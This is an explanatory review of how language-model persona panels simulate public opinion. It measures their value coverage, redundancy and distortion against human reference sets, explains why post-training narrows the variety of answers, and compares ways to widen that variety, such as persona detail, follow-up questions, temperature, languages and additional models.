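# Simulated Viewpoints and Value Coverage: What Adding More Gains and Where It Misleads

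## What a panel of simulated viewpoints is

A panel of simulated viewpoints is a set of answers to one question, written by one or more language models speaking as different kinds of people or from different positions. The description that tells a model whom to speak as is called a persona. It can be a single line, such as "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man" (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*), or it can include the transcript of a two-hour interview. Market researchers, pollsters and social scientists use these panels to estimate opinion, to try out a questionnaire before paying for fieldwork, and to guess how people who are hard to recruit would react.

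The practice took its present form in *Out of One, Many* (2022). Argyle, Busby and colleagues gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, short first-person life sketches based on real respondents to American election surveys, and called the model's answers "silicon samples". For the 2012 election, the model's average probability of a vote for Mitt Romney was 0.391, and the share of real respondents who reported voting for him was 0.404. For Donald Trump in 2016, the figures were 0.432 and 0.477.

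One of their studies cost $29 in model fees. At such prices, a panel of a thousand is only slightly harder to run than a panel of ten, so the builder needs to know what the extra members add.

### Answering as a persona

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. In an example from Argyle and colleagues, "home" is likely after "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, but changing "come" to "eat" reverses this. A persona is extra text at the front that shifts the probabilities in the same way. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

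Temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides each token's score by the temperature before it turns the scores into probabilities. At temperatures near zero, it almost always picks the most likely token. Higher temperatures give less likely tokens a better chance.

A simulated answer tends to be closer to the average answer of people who fit the persona's description than a randomly chosen person's answer would be. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. They built 14,000 personas, each from one respondent to the European Social Survey, and compared each model's answers to 15 attitude questions with that respondent's own. The simulated answers correlated at 0.59 (Gemini) and 0.55 (GPT-5-mini) with the estimated average answer for people of that profile. Real respondents' answers correlated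 with the same average at only 0.44, because people who share a profile still disagree. The simulated answers correlated at just 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the particular respondent behind each persona.

A persona's answer is therefore close to the typical answer for a type of person. Asking again restores little of the missing disagreement, since repeated runs added only 12% as much variation as the profile leaves unexplained among real people. Twenty personas are better understood as twenty estimates of typical answers than as twenty people.

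### Three uses of a panel

In the simplest use, the members answer without seeing one another's answers. The builder then reads the answers to see their range, counts them as votes, or averages them. Voting and averaging also raise a concern about correlated errors, which are mistakes that different members tend to make on the same items.

In multi-agent debate, the panel members interact. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. The copies almost always ended on a single shared answer. Such agreement is desirable in arithmetic, where one answer is right, but much less so when the goal is to collect a range of values. *MADA-RL* (2026) distinguishes this procedure from an older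 sense of "debate" in AI research, in which opponents argue against each other and a judge decides.

The third use is red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a system behave harmfully. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite test prompts as different people might phrase them, such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor. The hope is that prompts reflecting different backgrounds will expose different faults. The panel is worthwhile if even one persona leads to a serious fault, and the personas don't need to match a population.

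### Coverage, redundancy and distortion

Three quantities describe how well a panel does.

Value coverage is the share of a chosen group's values or positions that appear at least once in the panel. To measure it, the builder needs a human reference set, which is a collection of real people's answers. Redundancy is how much new members repeat earlier members' answers. Distortion is a systematic difference between the panel's answers and those of the people it represents.

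An invented example shows how the first two behave. Suppose people hold ten positions on some question, but the model can produce only six of them, whatever the persona, and each new persona is equally likely to take any of the six. The chance that a given one of the six is still missing after *n* personas is (5/6)ⁿ, so the expected number of different positions in the panel is 6 × (1 − (5/6)ⁿ).

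| Personas | Different positions, on average | Coverage | Answers that repeat an earlier position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 36% | 28% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 5.8 | 58% | 71% |
| 100 | 6.0 | 60% | 94% |

Coverage stops at 60% no matter how many personas the builder adds, while repetition keeps rising. A builder without a human reference set sees only that new answers no longer add new positions, and can easily mistake this for a complete panel. A second model would help only to the extent that it can produce positions outside the first model's six.

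Distortion can change while the other two stay the same. Suppose the ten positions are equally popular and two panels each give 100 answers. The first panel spreads its answers evenly over the six available positions, so 40 answers would have to change for it to match the population. The second gives 95 answers to one position and one to each of the other five, so 85 would have to change. Both panels cover 60% of the positions and contain 94 repeats.

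Low distortion does not guarantee coverage either. If 91% of people hold one position and 1% hold each of nine others, a panel that gives the majority view 100 times is only nine answers away from the true shares, but it covers only one of the ten positions.

Something similar happens with real surveys. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) treated each respondent as a full set of answers to 100 questions and measured the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one. For the hardest-to-match people in each comparison, they divided this distance by the corresponding distance between real people. A ratio of 1 means that the simulated sample covers the population as well as a second human sample would. On the American part of the World Values Survey, six models, including gpt-5.4-nano and gemini-3.1-flash-lite, had ratios between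 1.20 and 1.28.

For comparison, a simple statistical generator drew every answer independently from the true human shares. It matched those shares on each question but still had a ratio of 1.16, because real people hold opinions in combinations that independent draws do not reproduce. When Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the models' answers to match the human shares question by question, the ratios fell only to between 1.13 and 1.15. A panel can therefore pass a question-by-question check for distortion and still leave many actual people without a counterpart.

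### Every position, or every position in proportion

What counts as a good panel depends on which of two aims it serves. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls them Overton pluralism and distributional pluralism. Overton pluralism means including every reasonable position on a question at least once. The paper defines a reasonable answer as one that has suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or that significant parts of the population would agree with. This aim is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Distributional pluralism means giving positions in the proportions in which a population holds them.

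*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) describes a hypothetical city deciding whether to expand its car-free streets. Of its residents, 50% want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want no change. A panel of three that voices each position once fully meets the Overton standard, but it misrepresents the city's opinion because each position gets a third of the voices regardless of how many residents hold it.

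A panel that samples views in proportion to the population can also miss rare ones. If 1% of people hold a position and the builder draws 20 panel members this way, the chance that none of them holds it is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes roughly 300 draws. Proportional sampling is therefore an inefficient way to find rare views, but a panel built to find them will overstate how common they are. Sorensen and colleagues note that the two aims may conflict.

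A persona panel also depends on a third property, called steerable pluralism, which is the model's ability to reflect a given perspective faithfully when a user asks for it. If that ability is weak, the personas have different labels, but their answers do not differ as they should.

### Why the answers resemble one another

Developers build a language model in two stages, and both tend to favour the common answer. In the first, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, so the more often writers express a view, the more probable it becomes as a continuation. The resulting base model can still produce quite varied text. Sorensen and colleagues argue that this training pushes a model to reproduce answers in proportion to their frequency, though the proportions are those of people who write on the internet.

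The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of good responses. They then usually train it on human preferences, by having people compare answers and making the preferred kind more likely. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) sets out a standard version of this method, in which the ideal result multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(βr). Here *r* is the answer's reward, a score for how well people like it, and β sets how strongly training favors answers with higher rewards.

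Under this rule, small differences in reward can become large differences in probability. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and score 0.6 and 0.5, perhaps because slightly more raters preferred the first. With β at 10, the first answer ends up with 73% of the probability. With β at 50, it has more than 99%, and the view in the second answer almost disappears, even if nearly half the raters liked it. The raters also introduce a bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) summarises earlier work finding that people tend to prefer answers that are already likely under the base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct.

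Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the narrowing through the published training stages of the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model. They collected 16 answers to each prompt and estimated how many were truly different. The estimate was about 3.4 for the base model and about 1.8 for the finished assistants. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested questions of value, the version trained to reason before answering lost 78% of its variety in meaning, while its variety in wording held steady or increased. Someone judging a panel by eye could therefore mistake new phrasing for new opinions.

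The narrowing persists in newer models. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions and reports that the base model matched human behaviour better in almost every pair. It also reports that the gap widened across successive generations of Qwen, a family of Chinese open models.

Asking for a different persona does not fully undo the effect. Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards one side of value disagreements such as individualism versus collectivism. The models soon took that side by default. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the opposite side on request, mostly when they could no longer identify which answer matched that side. The training was deliberately one-sided, so the experiment shows the direction of the effect but not its size in commercial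 products.

Raising the temperature often does too little to vary a model's answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, worked mainly with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They put the same opinion question to the same persona 50 times at temperature 1, and for 57% of the persona-question pairs the answer never changed. In simpler tests, where they asked the model to choose between options with stated probabilities, it sometimes favored its first choice over its second by more than a million to one. Raising the temperature to 2, the highest available, would still leave those odds at about a thousand to one. Yet the model had usable information about disagreement that its one-at-a-time answers did not show. When they asked it once to estimate how the public's answers divide, its error against real survey results was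 less than half that of a panel of 100 personas.

Narrow output is not inevitable in language models. Skobelev and colleagues trained four small models on real survey answers. Before this training, two answers from the same model matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two human answers did for three of the models. With enough training data, all four came close to the human rate. However, this method requires many real people's answers, which many builders of panels hoped to do without.

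## Deciding what the panel should cover

Value coverage is a fraction, and the builder of a panel chooses the denominator. Someone must first decide whose values to include, how finely to divide them, and what counts as a match between a simulated answer and a real one. Each decision can change the score even if the panel stays the same.

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of gun control, on which it found six distinct viewpoints among Americans. Suppose a model's answer reflects only two of them: that gun laws should be stricter, which about 61% of participants held, and a mixed position, which about 5% held. Coverage is 2/6, or 33%, if all viewpoints count equally, and about 66% if each is weighted by the share of people who hold it. Equal weighting fits the Overton aim of including every reasonable position, while the weighted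 figure is closer to the share of people who would find their own view in the answer.

### Lists of values and survey options

The easiest reference set to obtain is an existing list, such as ValuePrism, a large dataset that pairs social situations with perspectives generated by a model and reviewed by people. A panel that covers such a list well matches another model's description of what people value. Reviewers can reject bad entries, but they are less likely to notice missing views.

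Lists also contain duplicates. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, found that only 48% of the samples in their version of ValuePrism had no redundant perspectives. They raised this to about 91% by removing near-copies and having a language model write new perspectives for samples left with fewer than five.

Duplicates distort the score when software does the matching. One simulated answer can look similar to several entries because they all use words from the question or the same moral phrases. To prevent this, Fu and colleagues hid the words that came from the question and accepted a pair only if each text was the other's best match. They then removed both texts before looking for the next pair, so no answer could count twice. However, any remaining duplicates still count in the denominator, so a panel has to include repeated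 answers to cover them.

Surveys draw on real people's answers. According to *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), GlobalOpinionQA contains 2,088 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. For 28,763 question-country pairs, it gives the share of respondents who chose each option. A smaller set called VITAL keeps 1,676 of these pairs, on health and the environment.

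The people who write a questionnaire decide how finely to divide opinion. If a question has four options, four different answers give full coverage, however much the reasons behind them vary. Wu and Bodhwani add that respondents cannot choose a view that nobody offered them. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) used an even coarser measure, the share of answers to yes-or-no questions that included both sides, which a panel of two can satisfy.

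### Asking people whether an answer represents them

Poole-Dayan and colleagues let people both define the viewpoints and judge the matches. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions, 15 on American political disputes and 45 on subjects such as work, religion and family. They recruited 1,208 English-speaking people in the United States whose mix of age, gender, ethnicity and party matched the population. Each person answered three questions, so each question had about 60 respondents.

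For every question, a participant did three things:

1. They wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters.
2. They rated answers from eight models on how well each represented that view, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
3. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

An algorithm identifies viewpoints by grouping people who voted alike, choosing the number of groups that separates them most clearly. A viewpoint counts as covered if its group gives a model's answer an average rating of at least 4. A model's score is the share of viewpoints it covers, averaged over the questions.

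The eight models, which included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.169, which implies roughly six viewpoints per question, so a typical answer covered two or three. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it, the score rose to 0.687. These pooled answers, the closest thing in the study to a panel, still missed almost a third of the viewpoints.

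Some of that gap may come from the matching rule. A viewpoint is supposed to count as covered when most of its holders feel represented, but the rule uses their average rating. If three people give an answer a 5 and two give it a 1, most of them feel represented, but the average is 3.4 and the viewpoint counts as missing.

A second result suggests that the rule is demanding. When viewpoints were weighted by how many people held them, every model except DeepSeek V3 scored below 0.524, the score an answer would get for covering only the most common viewpoint on each question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings may be noisier in large groups, since people who share a view can disagree about whether an answer expresses it.

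The choice of questions also affects how models rank. OpenAI's o4-mini came first on the political questions but last on the others when viewpoints were weighted by how many people held them. DeepSeek V3 had the best overall score but the lowest unweighted score on the political questions. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' earlier study, with 100 people and 30 questions, o4-mini had come first overall. A builder should therefore test models on the panel's own subject, because a general ranking may not hold for that subject.

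Neutral wording is a poor guide to coverage. Across seven models and the 15 political questions, the models that people judged more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints (a correlation of −0.41). Seven models are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern makes sense because a bland centrist answer can offend nobody and still leave out most positions.

Because human ratings are expensive, Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict them on the political questions. The prompt included each person's written view and some of that person's other ratings. The predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, barely better than the 0.70 from averaging the person's other ratings. They still ranked the models much as people's ratings did, with a rank correlation of 0.88, although they gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a score of 0.33 instead of 0.23. This is accurate enough for a first choice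 between models, but the method still needs real people's views and ratings on each question.

### Opinions from public discussions

Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, took their reference set from opinions that people had already written. Their method, PluralEval, uses about 1,200 threads from three Reddit forums. Two cover economics and politics. In the third, "Am I the Asshole", people ask strangers whether they behaved badly.

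PluralEval splits each comment in a thread into single opinions, groups similar ones and summarises each group as one viewpoint. It then prompts the model under test once for a set number of opinions, such as ten, on the thread's subject. A second model judges whether the response expresses each viewpoint from the thread. Recall, or value coverage, is the share of human viewpoints that appear in the response. Precision is the share of the model's opinions that match a human viewpoint.

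The main finding is that coverage falls when the prompt reveals what the user believes. In a related test, GPT-4.1 had to pick the more popular of two opinions from "Am I the Asshole", and its accuracy fell from 77.4% to 71.2% when the prompt included a belief. Panel builders should therefore keep their own views out of the prompts.

The automatic judge tends to count too many opinions as matches. In replies to reviewers, Mundada and colleagues reported that two people checked 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 80% of them. In most of the disagreements, the judge had accepted an opinion that was on the same topic as the human one but slightly different. If the judge had called 50 of the 100 pairs matches, and all 20 disagreements were of this kind, 40% of its matches would have been wrong. Mundada and colleagues argue that this bias affects every model alike, so comparisons between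 models still hold. But a builder who wants to know how much a panel covers gets a figure that is too high.

Groups of opinions can also overlap. One reviewer asked whether "morally right" and "socially acceptable" would count as two viewpoints or one. Human annotators preferred PluralEval's groups to those of another method 65.5% of the time, which is evidence of a better division but does not rule out duplicates.

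### How finely to divide the views

The model in the earlier example can produce only six of ten positions, which limits its coverage to 60%. If the builder merges the ten positions into "for" and "against", and the six include at least one of each, coverage rises to 100% even though the panel has no new viewpoints.

A reference set with many categories can also be too coarse if each category captures only a small part of what a person thinks. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, measured this with book reviews from Goodreads. They chose 100 books in five genres and took 1,500 human reviews of each. The reviews date from 2017 or earlier, before language models could have written them.

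Majer and colleagues scored the reviews at two levels. At the first, software split 1,000 reviews of each book into sentences and grouped sentences with similar meanings. Each group is an aspect, such as a complaint about how slowly an author writes. At the second, they counted how many sentences each review had in each group and used these counts to sort the reviews into five types, which they called perspectives. They set aside the other 500 reviews as a human comparison.

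Five models wrote 300 reviews per book for a subset of ten books and 100 per book for the full set. In one condition, the prompt asked for a review. In another, the model answered as personas drawn from a fixed set of 300, each writing one review per book. The table gives the average share of human aspects and perspectives that appeared at least once.

| Model | Aspects, plain prompt | Aspects, personas | Perspectives, plain prompt | Perspectives, personas |
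|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 72% | 98% | 29% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 92% | 32% | 38% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 73% | 76% | 43% | 40% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% | 69% | 38% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41% | 66% | 36% | 50% |

With personas, Gemini 2.5 covered almost every aspect that human reviewers mentioned but only about a third of the perspectives, while the held-out human reviews covered 97.6% of the perspectives. Ranking the five models with personas by aspect coverage gives the exact reverse of ranking them by perspective coverage. GPT-4.1 mini came last on aspects and first on perspectives. Gemini came first on aspects, so someone choosing a model by aspect coverage would have picked the one that covered the fewest perspectives.

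Suppose reviewers can like or dislike a book's plot, style and ending. There are six possible opinions and eight possible combinations of them. One review that likes all three features and another that dislikes all three cover every opinion, but only two of the eight combinations. With ten features, two such reviews would cover only two of 1,024 combinations. A panel meant to represent whole people therefore needs a reference set that keeps each person's opinions together.

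Rare aspects also appeared less often than they should have, even when coverage was nearly complete, which is possible because a single mention counts as covering an aspect. Lack of exposure probably doesn't explain the shortfall, since Majer and colleagues estimated that a text collection used to train the OLMo models contains about 150,000 Goodreads reviews.

Both sets of figures depend on how the software grouped the reviews. Dividing them into more than five perspectives could give different scores, and the results varied considerably between books. The aspects were mostly coherent. When GPT-4.1 was given five sentences and had to find the one from another aspect, it succeeded 72% to 95% of the time, against 20% by chance. But at least one aspect mixed opposite verdicts on the same topic, so a panel gets credit there for praising something that real readers disliked.

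*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) checks how close simulated texts come to individual human ones instead of using preset categories. A builder who does use categories should set them before looking at the panel's answers, and should separate two positions if the difference would change the decision. Scoring a second group of real people the same way, as Majer and colleagues did, also helps, because a panel that reaches 75% is doing well if the second group reaches only 80%.

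### Positions that nobody holds

If a panel is scored only on coverage, it can raise its score by producing every position it can, including ones that no real person holds, because there is no penalty for unsupported positions. OvertonBench has this weakness, since participants rate only whether their own view is represented.

Wu and Bodhwani recommend pairing coverage with what they call validity, the share of the panel's positions that also appear in the human reference set.

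Suppose people hold ten positions. One panel produces eight positions, six of which people hold, so its coverage is 60% (six of ten) and its validity is 75% (six of eight). Another panel produces 40, eight of which people hold. Its coverage is 80%, but its validity is only 20%, so its reader must find the eight real views among 32 invented ones.

The builder has to remove repeated positions before calculating validity. If 90 of 100 simulated answers express the same real position and the other 10 each express a different invented one, 90% of the answers match a human view, but only 1 of the 11 positions does.

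A panel may have low validity because the human reference set missed a real view, rather than because the panel invented one. With 60 people per question, as in OvertonBench, a view held by 5% of the population has about a 5% chance of being absent from the sample, and a view held by 1% has about a 55% chance. A panel that includes such a view will often score lower on validity as a result. Before dismissing unmatched positions, the builder can show them to a new group of people and ask whether anyone holds them.

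Validity also matters less for some purposes. Someone collecting arguments for a committee may welcome one that nobody in the reference set thought of, as long as it isn't presented as public opinion.

### Who is missing from the reference set

A panel can score 100% and still leave out everyone the reference set left out. OvertonBench's participants were English speakers living in the United States, although many of its questions came from people around the world, so a high score there is not evidence that a panel covers the range of opinion in India or Brazil. PluralEval depends on people who post on Reddit, and one reviewer noted that the site's users are disproportionately male. Online discussions also contain noise. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), another benchmark built from Reddit, reports that loosely related comments can get into its material.

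The Goodreads reviewers wrote in English about popular books, each with more than 1,500 reviews. The software then narrowed the range of opinions further by discarding sentences that did not belong to any group, so an opinion that only one or two readers expressed could drop out before scoring. Gemini's 98% is a share of the aspects that recurred often enough to form a group, and it does not measure coverage of the rarest ones.

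Small groups are even harder because a national survey may include thousands of people but only a handful who share a particular age, religion and region. Wu and Bodhwani warn that each further division leaves fewer respondents to support an estimate. In OvertonBench, a viewpoint held by 5% of the people who answered a question comes from about three people.

Ready-made references for particular groups barely exist. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by October 2026 and found four that met their criteria for measuring Overton pluralism. All four treated the population as a whole rather than measuring coverage within a particular country or social group. Someone building a panel to represent rural nurses, for example, will probably have to ask some of them for their views first.

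## Choosing what to vary: personas, detail, models or prompts

A builder can expand a panel by adding personas, describing each one in more detail, asking each one more questions, using more models, or changing the wording or language of the prompt. Products that simulate opinion often change several of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which change widened the range of answers. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) tested some of them separately on 100 open-ended questions that real users asked a chatbot, on subjects such as AI ethics, religion and economic systems.

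Yao ran seven models in March and April 2026: DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3.6 Plus. There were five levels of persona detail. The first had no persona, and the second gave an occupation in one sentence, such as "You are an elementary school teacher." The third added name, age, race, gender and location. The fourth added education, income, marital status, religion and politics, and the fifth added a life story of about 150 words. The four levels with personas described the same 20 invented Americans.

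Yao also compared three ways of collecting answers. With single answers, each persona responded once. In interviews, each persona responded and then got the follow-up "What else do you think about this topic?" twice. In discussions, five personas responded over three rounds and could read each other's responses.

### Measuring spread and overlap

Free-text answers are harder to compare than survey options because one answer can contain a dozen opinions. Yao handled this in three steps:

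1. DeepSeek v3.2 listed the opinions in each answer as separate sentences, leaving out facts, practical instructions and remarks about the speaker.
2. An embedding model turned each opinion into a list of 1,536 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. Software compared these lists to measure how far apart a panel's opinions were and how many of them another panel shared.

The extraction was reliable. Yao checked 398 of the listed opinions by hand and accepted 98% of them.

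Spread is the average distance between all pairs of opinions in a panel, where distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical sentences and near 0 for unrelated ones, so a panel that repeats a single opinion has a spread of 0. To measure overlap, the software grouped opinions with a similarity of about 0.65 or more. It then calculated the share of one panel's groups that had no close match in the other panel.

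Some groups lack a match by chance. When Yao randomly split DeepSeek's persona-free answers in half, about 29% of the groups in one half had no match in the other. Only a share well above that is evidence that two panels differ.

These groups are much narrower than OvertonBench's viewpoints, which numbered about six per question. DeepSeek's 20 answers without personas produced an average of 114 groups per question. The count ranged from 61 to 183 depending on how similar two opinions had to be to share a group.

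The experiment had no human reference set, so it measured variety and not value coverage.

### How much detail a persona needs

A one-sentence description of an occupation produced most of the gain in spread that the full biography did. The table shows the results for single answers, and its last column gives the gain from the occupation as a share of the gain from the full biography.

| Model | No persona | Occupation | Plus name, age, race, gender, place | Full biography | Share of gain from occupation |
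|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.598 | 0.666 | 0.685 | 0.702 | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.577 | 0.610 | 0.580 | 0.597 | 170% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.629 | 0.713 | 0.694 | 0.722 | 90% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.623 | 0.708 | 0.683 | 0.705 | 103% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.535 | 0.576 | 0.595 | 0.616 | 51% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.626 | 0.654 | 0.651 | 0.665 | 71% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.607 | 0.683 | 0.676 | 0.695 | 86% |

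A share above 100% means the full biography gave less spread than the occupation alone. The basic demographic details increased spread on DeepSeek and Llama, reduced it on GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini and Kimi, and made no clear difference on the other two models. Adding education, income, marital status, religion and politics then increased spread by only 0.004 on average.

Yao suggests that an occupation is linked to a wide range of training text, while demographic labels push answers towards stereotypes. The experiment did not test this explanation. It also added several details at once, so it cannot show which one narrowed the answers.

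Greater spread does not always mean new positions. One question was why some men are uncomfortable with assertive women. An answer generated without a persona gave the cause as "a complex mix of socialization, unconscious bias, and personal insecurity." Another, generated with a full biography, included the observation that girls who speak up in class get called bossy while boys get called leaders. This observation is new but supports much the same view.

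Yao asked 27 people to compare pairs of answers and judge which contained a broader range of viewpoints. They preferred the answer based on an occupation to the one based on basic demographics in 38% of judgments to 29%, and to the one based on a full biography in 44% to 27%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The judges saw individual answers, so their choices do not show whether answers based on 20 biographies differ more from one another than answers based on 20 occupations do.

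Personas also reduce the number of opinions in each answer. The average fell from 338 opinions per question without personas to 204 with full biographies. When Yao compared equal numbers of opinions, the biographies produced 13% to 61% more groups. But builders pay per answer, and adding an occupation gave slightly fewer groups per 20 answers on two models (107 instead of 114 on DeepSeek, and 67 instead of 75 on Llama) and more on the other five.

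Detail may still help a panel give opinions in the right proportions. In *DEEPPERSONA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) generated personas with about 200 attributes each and compared their answers with the World Values Survey in six countries. For the United States, the largest gap between the simulated and real cumulative shares averaged 33 percentage points, compared with 37 for a rival set of less detailed personas and 58 for a simple cultural prompt.

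However, the method changed more than the amount of detail. It drew ages, occupations and locations from tables so that the model could not fall back on its usual choices, and it deliberately included unusual traits. Either change could account for part of the improvement.

### Follow-up questions and discussions

Asking each persona for more answers was at least as useful as describing it in more detail. On all six models with complete results, Yao got a wider spread from an occupation and two follow-ups than from a full biography and a single answer. On Kimi K2.5, for example, the spread was 0.769 with the follow-ups and 0.705 with the biography.

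Most of the benefit came from the first follow-up. In interviews with full biographies, it increased spread by 0.018 to 0.046, while the second added only 0.006 to 0.015. The second still brought in more opinions, but they were not much further apart.

Discussions also gave more spread than single answers, but they weakened the effect of the personas. With equal numbers of opinions, full biographies increased the number of groups by 82% in interviews but by only 15% in discussions, where members tended to settle on the same explanations.

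Yao recommends running both interviews and discussions and merging the results. On average, 79% of the opinion groups from one method had no match in the other, about 50 percentage points above the chance level. But that chance level came from answers without personas, and a much smaller change made almost as much difference. Keeping the discussion format and the same five people but removing their life stories left 77% of groups without a match, averaged across six models, compared with 82% for switching from interviews to discussions on the same models.

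Much of the new material may therefore come from running the panel again rather than from changing the method. A builder can check this by running the same procedure twice with the same personas. If the second run adds as many new opinions as a different procedure does, repeating the cheaper procedure is simpler.

### Adding personas

To see what extra personas add, Yao randomly divided the 20 full biographies into groups of five. The share of one group's opinion clusters that had no match in another group ranged from 59% on Llama to 82% on Gemini. At first sight, a second group of five personas brings mostly new opinions.

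Part of this difference probably comes from sample size. Each group of five produced roughly 40 to 65 opinions, while the halves used to set the 29% chance level contained about 164 each. An opinion is less likely to have a match among 50 others than among 164, even if both sets come from the same source.

Yao recommends adding personas rather than adding detail to existing ones, but the evidence for this is thin. On a second measure of overlap, a new group of five added about as much as rewriting the same 20 people in more detail, and the two comparisons used panels of different sizes. Going from five to 20 personas also barely changed the spread, though the larger panel could still contain more opinions, because spread is an average distance and doesn't count different opinions.

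Adding personas alone does not cover the human range. In the Goodreads study, it added many individual opinions but few of the missing combinations.

### Temperature, requests for variety and wording

In Yao's experiment, adding an occupation increased spread by 0.028 to 0.085, and two simpler methods did much less. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 increased spread by 0.001 to 0.004 on the five models tested, and the answers to the question about assertive women began with the same sentence at both temperatures. Telling the model to "consider diverse perspectives" increased spread by 0.001 to 0.015.

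Assigning personality traits, such as "analytical" or "skeptical", worked better. It gave about 37% of the gain from assigning occupations, although it used only five descriptions for 20 answers. Giving members different identities seems to matter more than asking each one to be broad-minded.

Instructions to be different also failed to increase spread in discussions. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Yao told the members either to respond neutrally or to bring out disagreements. The second instruction increased the number of opinions per question from 72 to 120, but spread fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.716. Asking each member for a point that nobody had raised reduced spread to 0.680. Yao attributes this to members rebutting or refining what is already in the discussion, which produces many small variations on it.

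A measure based on embeddings can rise sharply while the number of ideas stays almost the same. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics and tried five alternative wordings. The strongest wording told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. With that wording, a measure of how many directions the answers varied in rose from 43.7 to 120.2 across all the models.

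A language model then labelled the main idea in each answer. The effective number of ideas (the number of equally common ideas that would give the same variety) rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that was not statistically significant. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify, but the share of answers it could not classify roughly doubled, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

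### Using other languages

Changing a prompt's language can vary the answers more than changing its wording, at least on older models. In *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3 models on statements about social norms that 25% to 75% of human annotators agreed with, such as "You should not feel obligated to go to your family reunions." Each method produced three answers per statement. The multilingual method used English, Chinese and Japanese.

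Three answers to an agree-or-disagree question can only be unanimous or split two to one. The scores for GPT-4o imply a split on about 8% of statements with prompts reworded in English, 15% with random personas, and 25% with the strongest multilingual prompts. Three randomly chosen people would split on 56% to 75% of such statements, so even the best method left the panel much more uniform than the people it was meant to resemble.

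The language itself may not have been the main cause, because the strongest prompts also gave the model a name, a birthplace and a favourite food. GPT-4o scored almost the same when it received those details in English. Translation made a larger difference for the other models, but in preliminary tests, language without any cultural cue did not help.

Translation was more clearly useful for accuracy. When asked to name Chinese people in various professions, the model gave a verifiable name 92% of the time if the prompt was in Chinese and included the extra details, compared with 81% if the prompt gave the same details in English. But answers can also vary between languages because of mistakes. The two Llama models performed too poorly in languages such as Nepali and Thai to be included in the tests on those languages. The results also don't show that the Chinese answers match what people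 in China think.

*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related method in which Qwen3 reasons in a language chosen at random from about 100. Variety still levelled off as the number of answers grew, but more slowly than when the model always reasoned in one language.

### Adding models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) gives reason to doubt that a second model often produces positions that the first one misses. The study put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25 of the models, with 50 answers per request from each. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

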